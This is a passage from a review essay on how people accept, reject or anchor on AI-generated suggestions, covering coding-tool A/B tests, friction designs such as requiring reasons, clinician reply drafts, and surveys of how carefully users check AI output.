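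Workers resisted some of the model's labels but not others. For "reflections on the conversation", agreement between GPT-4's labels and the workers', on a scale from 0 to 1, was very poor without suggestions (0.13) and still fairly poor with them (0.40). For "health education and support", it rose from 0.20 to 0.76. When workers saw the model's labels in a list, the number of quotes labelled as being about basing decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. Anyone analysing the conversations would then get a different picture of why people got vaccinated.

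This doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse, because unaided workers often disagreed with each other and the suggestions may have included things they had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing speakers' attributes from what they say, a model correctly linked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to the label "vegetarian" after human annotators had missed it. Annotators in that project saw the model's labels only after making their own decisions, which lets people benefit from the suggestions without anchoring on them.

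The order matters especially when researchers use the labels to test the model. In the vaccine study, GPT-4's labels had an average score of 0.47 when judged against those of unaided workers, but the same labels scored 0.79 when judged against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. A company that evaluates its drafts by how little people change them could overrate them in the same way.

### When correcting a mistake takes effort

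People can also leave a mistake in place because fixing it takes too much work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The correct figure was in a table, so participants didn't need specialist knowledge. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged.

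The earlier cost model predicts this, because checking is less worthwhile when mistakes take more effort to fix. It also predicts that people will check more carefully when mistakes cost them money, but a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small to matter, or people may not have been making the trade-off the model assumes.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have influenced them. But sceptical people may be more careful in general, so making someone more sceptical wouldn't necessarily improve their checking.

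Better drafts can reduce the number of mistakes that get through even if people check less carefully. Suppose 30% of drafts are flawed, and people accept 60% of the sound drafts and 35% of the flawed ones. Then 20% of the accepted drafts will be flawed. If a better model reduces the share of flawed drafts to 5%, only 5% of accepted drafts will be flawed even if people accept everything. The remaining flaws will probably be harder to catch, though, because better models tend to eliminate obvious mistakes, such as code in the wrong language, before mistakes that depend on context.

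## Experiments that present suggestions differently

Few studies of presentation show people exactly the same text in different ways. In those that come closest, people accept more suggestions when the text appears sooner, and fewer bad ones when they have to give a reason for accepting. Two comparisons from earlier sections also varied presentation. However, the comparison of inline suggestions with a list of arguments measured opinions rather than acceptance, and the comparison of suggested sentences with whole drafts also changed the text.

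### Copilot's randomized tests

Microsoft's VS Code team describes several tests on Copilot users in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). Each test randomly assigned users to different versions of the editor for five days to two weeks. The versions compared here used the same language model, so differences in acceptance should come from how the editor handled the model's text.

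Copilot normally shows the first useful part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and then reveals the rest. In one test, the team turned off this progressive display for one group of programmers, who saw nothing until the whole response was ready. They accepted 10.22% fewer suggestions than programmers with progressive display, but they also saw 6.51% fewer, so acceptance per suggestion shown was only about 4% lower (0.8978 ÷ 0.9349 = 0.96). More than half of the drop in accepted suggestions came from programmers seeing fewer of them.

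It isn't clear why fewer suggestions appeared. Programmers may have typed on before the full text was ready, but the average wait for the suggestions they did see hardly changed. The editor may also count a long suggestion more than once when showing it in parts. That would fit the finding that the amount of accepted code still in the file after 30 seconds didn't change measurably (an estimated fall of 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 6.8% to a rise of 4.2%). Progressive display may lead people to press Tab more often without adding much code.

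The team tested four other changes in the same way:

| Change to the editor | Suggestions shown | Suggestions accepted | Accepted per suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive display switched off | −6.5%* | −10.2%* | −4.0% |
| Older method of speeding up the model | −8.4%* | −7.9%* | +0.6% |
| Edits no longer simplified before display | +0.2% | −1.3% | −1.4% |
| Ignored suggestions no longer reappear in another form | −5.3% | −1.5% | +4.0% |
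| 0.2-second pause before stored suggestions removed | +2.1% | −4.7% | −6.6% |

(Asterisks mark statistically significant changes. The last column is calculated from the other two, so it has no significance test.)

Suggestions took 11% longer to appear with the older speed-up method. Programmers saw fewer of them but accepted about the same share of those they saw, so the delay seems to have given them fewer chances to accept suggestions without making them more critical. But the model's responses were also about 13% shorter in this group, so speed may not have been the only difference.

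If the model proposes to replace a line with the same line plus a few words, the editor can show the extra words as ghost text instead of displaying the old and new versions side by side. This simplification changes how the edit looks but not the resulting code. Switching it off had no measurable effect on acceptance, though an effect would be hard to detect if only a small share of suggestions looked different.

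The fourth test shows that more exposure doesn't always help. When programmers ignored a completion, the editor sometimes offered the same text again in another form. Programmers explicitly dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped doing this, with no measurable loss of acceptances or retained code, so the repeated suggestions seem mostly to have annoyed people.

The team measured 12 outcomes in each comparison and didn't correct for the number of tests. The 10.22% fall in acceptances would remain significant after a strict correction (p = 0.0002), but the 6.51% fall in suggestions shown would not (p = 0.011). The total effect of progressive display is therefore more certain than the split between its two parts.

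### Suggestions that vanish too soon

A change at Google had a larger effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. When a developer at the company pastes code, a tool called Smart Paste suggests edits that fit it to the surrounding code, such as renaming a variable. The developer presses Tab to accept them. In the first version, the suggestion vanished as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled away, and users complained that they were dismissing suggestions by accident. Google then kept each suggestion on screen for at least two seconds unless the developer started typing. Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2026) report in *Smart Paste* that this raised the acceptance rate by 30.4%.

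If that increase is relative and brought the rate to the 45% that Google later measured, the earlier rate was about 34.5%. People would then have accepted roughly one more suggestion in every ten.

Nguyen and colleagues don't describe randomly assigning developers to the two versions. They found that acceptance rose over time with no change to the model, as developers learned that adjusting an imperfect fix was quicker than repairing the pasted code. Some of the 30.4% could come from that trend. The team also retrained the model during development, so the suggested text may have changed too.

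Still, a sizeable effect is plausible, because the old version counted a suggestion as rejected when a developer lost it by accidentally moving the cursor. Keeping the text on screen gave people time to accept fixes they may already have wanted, rather than pushing them to accept ones they would otherwise have turned down. After the tool's release, 58% of the characters it added were still in the file 30 minutes later, compared with 54% for ordinary code completion. Without the same figure from before the change, it isn't clear whether the extra acceptances were as good as the earlier ones.

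### Raising the rate by showing less

A company can also raise its acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that people would probably reject. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on the logs of Copilot users at Microsoft to predict which suggestions programmers would accept. They then calculated what would have happened if the editor had hidden the suggestions least likely to be accepted. The text of the suggestions stayed the same because programmers had already seen them, but the analysis was a calculation from past data, not a randomized trial.

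In one setting, the filter hid 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. For every 1,000 suggestions, that gives:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 471 |
| Accepted | 225 | 179 |
| Acceptance rate | 22.5% | 38.0% |

The filter hides 529 suggestions, including 46 that programmers had accepted. The acceptance rate rises by more than two-thirds, even though no individual suggestion has improved and the number accepted falls by a fifth.

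Mozannar and colleagues report a larger rise in the acceptance rate, to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Their formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions to account for those wrongly hidden. But the 46 wrongly hidden suggestions are 4.6% of all suggestions, or about 20% of the accepted ones, so the correct rate is 38%.

Filtering can still help programmers, because reading a suggestion takes time. The researchers calculate how likely acceptance has to be before a suggestion is worth showing:

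(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

If a suggestion appears without a wait, a programmer might need 3 seconds to check it, 5 to edit it after accepting it, or 20 to write the code by hand. Accepting it then saves 15 seconds, not counting the check, so showing it saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 3 ÷ 15, or 20%. A suggestion with a 10% chance would save 1.5 seconds on average but take 3 to check. The editor should hide it, because the programmer would finish sooner, even though they would accept less AI code.

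A company that treats the acceptance rate as the goal risks favoring very short suggestions. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems and used their model to predict which opening portion of each a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the programmer had already written the first line or more, the model's top choice lay within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was only the first token, which is a word or part of one. A tool that followed these predictions would offer code in tiny pieces and have a high acceptance rate. This result may partly reflect the short suggestions in the training data, but the company would still have an incentive to shorten suggestions, because a programmer is more likely to agree with one line than with all ten.

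Fewer suggestions also explain much of the rise in acceptance rate in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, which tested delaying suggestions with nine developers. At first, the tool made a suggestion after every keystroke, and developers accepted 267 of 5,460 (4.9%). With fixed pauses of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, they accepted 189 of 1,225 (15.4%). When the pause adapted to their recent behaviour, they accepted 192 of 1,032 (18.6%).

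The acceptance rate nearly quadrupled, but the number of acceptances didn't rise. The phases may have differed in length, so the counts aren't directly comparable. The phases also ran in sequence, without random assignment, and a later suggestion is based on more of the developer's code, so the suggested text wasn't constant.

Most of the gain in acceptance probably came from no longer replacing one suggestion with another at every keystroke, which left developers with fewer suggestions to reject. The tool also used about a quarter as much computing per acceptance. The researchers emphasise the drop in "blind" rejections, made within 0.3 seconds, before developers could have read the suggestion. These fell from 453 in the first phase to three in the last, but excluding all 453 would raise the first phase's acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%.

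### Accepting all suggestions, choosing one by one, or giving reasons

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) mixed good and bad suggestions to test whether presentation changes which ones people accept, which the acceptance rate alone can't show. Students in a data science course at a US university spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for using data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it.

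The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal. Students saw all eight suggestions at once, along with a note that AI can make mistakes.

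The researchers randomly assigned students to three groups. The first could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept only some. The second had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. The third did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The suggestions fitted each student's own proposal, so their wording differed across groups, but they followed the same design. The researchers checked 152 suggestions, and 147 matched that design.

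| | Accept-all option (62 students) | One by one (65) | One by one, with reasons (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | – | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | – | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight | 32.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Requiring students to give reasons cut their acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points, with declines for all four types of flaw. It did not significantly change their acceptance of sound suggestions, so students didn't simply become less accepting of suggestions in general. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 percentage points to 45.

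The comparison between the first two groups is less conclusive. Students were about as likely to accept everything when it took eight decisions as when it took one. Tao and colleagues conclude that splitting a decision into parts doesn't by itself change how students decide. But the groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 percentage points in one direction to 18 in the other, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial effect from an accept-all button.

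A technical error also removed the most useful data from the accept-all group. Students who chose to accept "some" suggestions went to a second screen, where a configuration mistake stopped them from selecting more than one. Their first choice was still valid, because they made it before reaching that screen. But there is no record of which suggestions they wanted, so the experiment can't show whether an accept-all option leads people to accept more flawed text. The share who accepted everything is a crude substitute, because a student who wanted seven of the eight suggestions and one who wanted two would both have chosen "some".

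Including the four students in this group who didn't finish would make little difference. Even if they had all chosen "some", the share accepting everything would have been 30.3%.

The extra clicks evidently didn't make the students who accepted everything read closely. In the group that decided one by one without reasons, they took a median of 53 seconds for all eight suggestions, compared with 121 seconds for the other students.

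The reasons students wrote were often shallow too. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote only a phrase such as "worth adding". Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem, while 24 objected that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Eighteen of those 24 gave no other reason, so some would presumably have accepted a fictitious source if it had supported their side.

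It is also unclear why the requirement worked. The extra time spent writing may have helped, or being asked for reasons may have made students suspect that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues argue against the second explanation because students didn't become less willing to accept sound suggestions. But suspicion could also have made students read more carefully and reject mainly the flawed ones. Adding a group that wrote about something unrelated for the same length of time would help separate these explanations.

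### Advice after a delay, on request or after a first answer

An interface can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In two of the five designs, the advice appeared immediately. In the other three, participants had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The researchers assigned the designs at random and kept the recommendations the same.

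The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice later or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Friction reduced reliance on wrong advice but didn't remove it. Participants with no AI still did much better on the questions where the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the advice was right. Given that the advice was wrong a quarter of the time, the table implies that people correctly answered about 72% of the questions with right advice when it appeared at once and 67% when it didn't.

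The three kinds of friction didn't differ significantly in their effects, but they may have worked for different reasons. People who had to click to see the advice couldn't follow it if they never clicked, so relying on it less doesn't necessarily mean they thought more carefully. People who had answered before seeing the advice may have wanted to stick with their answer.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found strong signs of such attachment among specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments together with the image, and eight had to record their own diagnoses first. Both groups had the same images and AI output. The researchers balanced the groups by experience but don't say that they assigned people at random.

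When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own diagnosis first. After seeing the AI's assessment, the second group revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including 5% of those on which they and the AI had initially disagreed.

The experiment also gives a rare measure of a visual marker's effect. Radiologists could see the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage, and a red triangle appeared if it was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be almost equally likely to be real. Yet radiologists who saw the AI from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than one just below it.

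The triangle probably didn't cause all of that. The other group's reports also jumped, by 11 points, although that group had made nearly all its decisions before seeing any triangles. Some of the findings above the line were probably easier to see. The difference of 13 points is a better estimate of the triangle's influence, but it is still rough because the triangle also showed people that the AI had classed the finding as present.

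Showing the AI's assessment first didn't make the radiologists much more accurate (91% against 90%), although the AI alone scored 94%. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who saw the AI's assessment first did slightly better when it was right (96% against 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, these small differences could be due to chance.

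These results fit query theory, since thinking of an answer first reduced the AI's influence. But both experiments used short answers. Someone who writes a full reply first loses the time saving and may have little use for a draft. Noy and Zhang offered ChatGPT to people who had already finished writing, and most had little use for it. Noting only the main advice before opening the draft would keep most of the time saving.

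### Comments in the margin compared with chat

Where AI text appears may also affect how much of it people accept at a time. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) asked 22 students to revise essays in Microsoft Word with two AI tools, one that placed comments beside the sentences they referred to and one that was a chat window. Every student used both, in random order, for one task on grammar and style and another on structure.

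In the grammar and style task, students pasted an average of 35 words at a time with comments and 199 with chat. They changed 7% of the essay with comments and 23% with chat. One student said they read over the revised essay in chat and then copied all of it. In the structure task, students also pasted more text at a time from chat, but the share of the essay they changed didn't differ significantly between chat and comments.

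The text differed between the two conditions, as well as where it appeared. The comments averaged 29 words and the chat responses 302, so students could paste far more from chat in a single action. Short comments also tend to describe a problem, while a chat response can contain a complete rewrite. The difference in editing may therefore come as much from what the AI wrote as from where the software displayed it. Showing the same short comments in a chat window would separate these two effects.

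### What friction costs

In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who didn't accept every suggestion took a median of 297 seconds when they had to give reasons and 121 seconds when they didn't, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion. Half the suggestions were flawed, and the requirement kept students from accepting 24% of the flawed ones. Students therefore spent about 3 extra minutes for each flawed suggestion avoided (22 ÷ (0.5 × 0.24) ≈ 183 seconds).

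Current models make far fewer mistakes than this. If one suggestion in 20 were flawed, avoiding each mistake would take about 31 minutes, even if people wrote their reasons just as carefully. They probably wouldn't, because writing 20 reasons to catch one mistake soon becomes routine. The effort might still be worthwhile where a mistake could do serious harm.

Asking radiologists to judge an image before seeing the AI's suggestion may slow them down less than expected. Fogliato and colleagues predicted a delay, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

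People also tend to dislike being slowed down. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found the designs with friction more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, they liked the designs with friction only slightly less on average (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The radiologists who judged first rated the AI as less useful. Students rated the mental demand at 81 out of 100 with comments and 52 with chat, but with comments they also felt more in control and more like the main contributor to the revision. A company that chooses the interface its users say they prefer may remove the step that helps them catch mistakes.

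The third drawback is that people can miss good text. In the writing course, friction made no measurable difference to how people handled sound suggestions, though the result doesn't rule out a small loss. In the meal experiment, the gains on bad advice and the losses on good advice roughly cancelled out. That balance depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the accuracy rates in the meal experiment, if only 5% of the advice were wrong, friction would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

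Friction may also mainly help the people who need it least. When the AI was wrong, friction clearly increased the number of fully correct answers among participants who said they enjoy demanding thought, but not measurably among the others. Both groups became better at spotting which ingredient to remove. Asking people for reasons can't give them knowledge they lack, and students who recognised that the theory was invented often relied on what they already knew about learning.

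### Easier to notice or there by default

Progressive display, longer-lasting suggestions and red triangles all make AI output easier to notice without making it the default. They mainly give people a better chance to accept it, so their effects can't be generalized to coding agents.

Google considered a true default for Smart Paste, in which the tool would apply its edits automatically and show a link for reviewing them. It dropped the idea after a user study in which even occasional mistakes disrupted developers' work and reduced their trust, and all the participants preferred to decide for themselves. Google also considered a light-bulb icon that developers would click to see a suggestion, but rejected it because people tended not to notice the icon and accepting a fix took several steps. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how much AI code developers kept under either design, so we can't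 tell from the study how strongly a default would affect them.

None of the studies reported here inserts text for one group and only offers the same text to another. The translators who worked from Google Translate found text already in the box, but the study compared this with an empty box, not with a draft they could request. The closest is an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, which showed people GPT-4's labels either in a list or already highlighted among the possible answers. The format mattered much less than whether people saw the labels at all, but this may not hold for paragraphs, which take far longer to judge and replace.

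A hospital could fill this gap by generating a draft for every message and randomly choosing half of the drafts to appear already in the reply box, while the rest appear only if the clinician clicks a button. Researchers would need to compare all the replies patients received, including those clinicians wrote themselves. To test whether pre-filling also leads clinicians to leave more errors in their replies, they could repeat the comparison in a simulation with errors planted in some drafts.

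## Interviews and surveys: why people say they accept

Researchers use interviews and surveys to learn what logs and experiments can't show, such as whether someone accepted a suggestion because they agreed with it, liked its wording or wanted to finish sooner. But people can report only the reasons they notice, and they may prefer to give the ones that sound best. Their accounts are therefore good evidence of what they value in AI text, but don't reliably show how much it influenced them.

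### Writers who watched their own sessions

For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Naaman and colleagues asked 19 people in the US and UK to write about social media with a GPT-3 assistant that argued for one side, as in the 2023 social media experiment. Right afterwards, an interviewer replayed each person's session, pausing when a suggestion appeared or the writer responded to it, and asked what they had been thinking. With the replay, participants relied less on memory, though they could still have made up a reason on the spot.

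Participants most often said they accepted suggestions because they broadly agreed with the content. For some, it was enough that a suggestion didn't contradict what they planned to say. Participants also accepted suggestions because they admired the prose. One thought it read like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and "started believing in it" for that reason. Others found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to write one.

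The fourth reason was that participants saw suggestions as starting points they could change later. One said suggestions were "more like a default", and another said that if they agreed with one, they "would leave it in". But these suggestions were ghost text, which enters the document only if the writer accepts it. Some people evidently experience a grey sentence at the cursor as already part of their text. Ghost text may therefore act as a reference point, as a true default does, even though doing nothing rejects it.

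Agreeing with the text or admiring it depends on its quality, both what it says and how well it says it, while treating it as a default has more to do with how it is presented. Readers can't tell from the interviews how much each reason contributes, because the researchers don't report how often each applied, and participants often had several at once.

Good suggestions could also make people less careful with later ones. One participant read the suggestions in full until about the fourth sentence, then began pressing Tab before finishing them. The earlier cost model would predict this of someone who has come to expect good suggestions.

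People rejected suggestions that they disagreed with, that didn't sound like them, or that seemed unoriginal. Three of the 19 people found the assistant a constant intrusion. One of them, a trained writer, typed fast to stop it from offering ideas.

### Judging a suggestion before having an idea

Bhat and colleagues describe three steps. First, the suggestion captures the writer's attention. It appears when they pause, often to work out what to say next, and they stop thinking about their own sentence to read the AI's. Next, they decide whether to include it, mainly by asking whether they agree with it. Finally, they personalise the text by changing words or adding their own experiences.

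One participant accepted a general sentence from the AI about social media connecting people, then wrote about their own life to explain why they had said it. Their experience illustrated the AI's idea, whereas in ordinary writing personal experience often supplies the idea. The same person deleted "overall" from the AI's phrase "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. But the edit made the claim no less positive, and arguably made it stronger.

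Accepting only suggestions they agree with does little to keep people to their own ideas, because they agree with many things they would never have thought of saying. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote about. Two people who disliked the assistant's suggestions began arguing against them.

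### Suggested topics in people's own words

To see whether this happened on a larger scale, the researchers analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People wrote with an assistant in 829 of them and unaided in the other 462. A language model assigned parts of the essays and suggestions to 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and staying in touch with friends.

| Measure | Whole essay | Only words the writer typed |
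|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each 1-point rise in its share of suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of mentioning a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

Suppose a writer has a 20% chance of mentioning addiction without a suggestion about it. Odds 3.97 times as high would raise that chance to about 50%, and odds 1.65 times as high would raise the chance of writing about it in their own words from 20% to about 29%.

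These coefficients probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued what people had already written, so someone who began writing about addiction would have received more suggestions about addiction. Obvious topics probably also appear often in both essays and suggestions. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the original experiment assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. The assistants therefore changed the topics of the essays. The evidence that they also changed what people typed themselves is weaker because it rests on the correlations.

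The same logs show that judging suggestions takes time. On average, writers took 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Based on how long unaided writers paused, the researchers estimate that suggestions would have been visible to them for 72 seconds, so people with an assistant probably spent at least 37 seconds evaluating its text. When writers say that accepting is less effort, they may mean that reading is easier than composing, even if it is not much faster.

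### Why writers feel in control

The interviewees felt in control because they could always reject a suggestion or edit it later. One noticed that their essay had moved away from their neutral position but didn't mind, because they could have undone the change. Another said that the AI had not influenced them, since they had rejected some of its suggestions.

That is a natural way to judge one's independence, but it leaves out which ideas the writer considered. A writer who rejects half the suggestions has still spent the session considering the AI's topics instead of looking for their own. This may help explain why most people in the opinion experiments saw biased suggestions as balanced.

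*From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports that writers felt strong ownership of their text because they could request suggestions when they wanted and choose whether to accept them. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people who relied heavily on AI drafts, often making only small edits, still felt that they were the authors. The feeling of control therefore seems to depend more on being able to change the text than on changing it. If so, asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether a tool influences what they write.

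### Developers who notice little change

Programmers may also be unaware of how their work has changed. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two years of logs from 400 users of JetBrains' AI Assistant with logs from 400 people who never used it. Monthly deletions, including backspaces and undos, grew each month by an average of 102 among AI users and 7.6 among non-users. After two years, the typical AI user was making roughly 2,400 more deletions a month than at the start.

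In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, half said the tools had not changed how often they edited their code. JetBrains concludes in *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026) that changes in behaviour are "largely invisible to the developers themselves".

We can't tell whether survey respondents who reported no change in their editing were wrong, because the survey and the logs came from separate samples. Many respondents did notice a change in the direction the logs show, since 43.5% said they edited more and only 6.5% said they edited less.

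The developers could have been right about their own habits even though they made more deletions. AI users' typing also grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. For every 100 extra characters, AI users made about 17 extra deletions and non-users about 10. Much of the rise in deletions may reflect more typing, which a developer might not think of as more editing. AI users also chose to use the tool, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

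### People who misjudge which emails they want drafted

A better test compares the reasons people give with the choices they make. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, wrote 16 work scenarios with GPT-5's help. The scenarios varied in whether the email was urgent, whether it was hard to write, whether the sender was more or less important, and whether it was routine. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft.

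Effort predicted these choices best. Across the scenarios, it had a correlation of 0.597 with how strongly people preferred a draft, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, but participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, where 1 is the most important. They overrated urgency but did not overlook effort. The estimate for urgency is also imprecise, because with only 16 scenarios, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

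Participants mentioned effort more often than urgency while choosing, but urgency more often in the final survey. Of the reasons they gave while choosing, 27.5% concerned effort (14.7% mentioned the difficulty of drafting and 12.8% said an email was too simple to need AI) and 20.3% mentioned urgency. In the survey, 66% of participants mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. People seem to give more accurate reasons while choosing than when they look back.

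Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are stressful and therefore easier to remember, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. The second explanation matters for studies of acceptance because saving effort is one of the main reasons to accept a draft, and people may be reluctant to admit it.

The experiment measured which imaginary emails people wanted drafted for them. Participants saw no drafts, so the experiment didn't test whether they also misjudge their reasons for accepting one.

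### Relief, kindness and the time clinicians think they save

Clinicians often say they value a draft as a starting point. When Tai-Seale and colleagues asked physicians in San Diego whether they would recommend the tool, several said this even though they usually had to edit the text. Some appreciated the kinder tone, which let them send a warmer message without typing it. Others found the drafts "too nice and wordy". One physician said the drafts' advice to come in for an examination relieved the pressure to solve everything by message. Another complained that the drafts always recommended an appointment, which was little use to patients who needed urgent help.

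One physician used drafts most when covering for colleagues, because they didn't know those patients as well and had less need to personalise the reply. This is a sensible reason to accept a draft, but it could be risky, because a doctor who doesn't know the patient is less likely to notice that a fluent draft has left out something important.

At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues surveyed clinicians before and after the five-week pilot, and 73 answered both times. Their average mental workload score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 out of 100, and their work exhaustion from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Of 13 comments about time, 12 were positive, although the logs showed no time saved.

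The researchers suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. One clinician said the drafts saved them the work of translating medical knowledge into language for patients, which they "hadn't ever realized" they were doing.

Still, the fall in workload is surprisingly large for a tool that clinicians used in only a fifth of replies. The pilot had no comparison group, and Garcia and colleagues warn that the novelty of the tool and taking part in a study may have improved the scores. Fewer than half the clinicians in the pilot completed both surveys.

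Clinicians' opinions roughly matched their behaviour. The survey asked how likely they were to recommend the tool. The score below is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less.

| Stanford staff | Average use of drafts | Recommendation score (respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care pharmacists | 44% | 71 (7) |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 29% | 50 (10) |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practitioners | 24% | −19 (21) |
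| Primary care physicians and advanced practitioners | 15% | 13 (30) |
| Primary care nurses | 11% | −60 (5) |

The staff who used drafts most were also the most eager to recommend them, though the groups were tiny. Self-reports may therefore show more reliably whether people like a tool than how much time it saves.

The contrast between felt and measured benefits also appears outside Stanford. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings from drafted replies were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Staff at the Dutch hospital used drafts without saving time overall, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggested that staff might value the phrasing, the tone or the reduced mental effort. This is their interpretation of the logs, but it fits what clinicians elsewhere say.

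When each message takes less work, people can also feel encouraged to send more of them. In *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, 93 clinicians estimated that drafts saved them a median of 1.1 minutes per result, and 42% felt motivated to send comments explaining results more often. Even if their estimate is right, the extra comments could use up some of the time saved.

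### How many people say they accept without checking

Survey estimates of how often people review AI text vary widely, partly because the questions differ. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verified AI code. Both figures could be accurate, since a developer can verify code by running a few tests and skimming the result, without reading every line. Among METR's open-source developers, 75% said they read every line, but they were a careful and unusual group.

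Almost all the developers in Bangladesh (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, but careful reviewers miss bugs too, so this doesn't show that they were careless. Those who read more carefully were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68). Both answers came from the same questionnaire, so people who like to think of themselves as careful could have produced part of that correlation.

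*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 health professionals at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI for documents such as discharge summaries, mostly through ChatGPT, said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. They may have skimmed the other 30% or checked only the risky parts, so they didn't necessarily accept those outputs unread. People who trusted the tools more tended to check less (correlation of −0.31).

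Of these regular users, 64% had found an error that could have affected a patient's care. They reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had never found such an error. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that finding errors makes people more careful. The reverse is also plausible, because people who check more will find more errors. Some of those who had never found an error may have missed one.

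Developers who carefully review AI code don't always check what the agent does while producing it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all AI code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without a close look. An agent that asks permission stops until the developer answers, so approving is the quickest way to get back to work. In the survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line code review can't keep pace with agents, and 51% found problems hard to spot in plausible-looking code.

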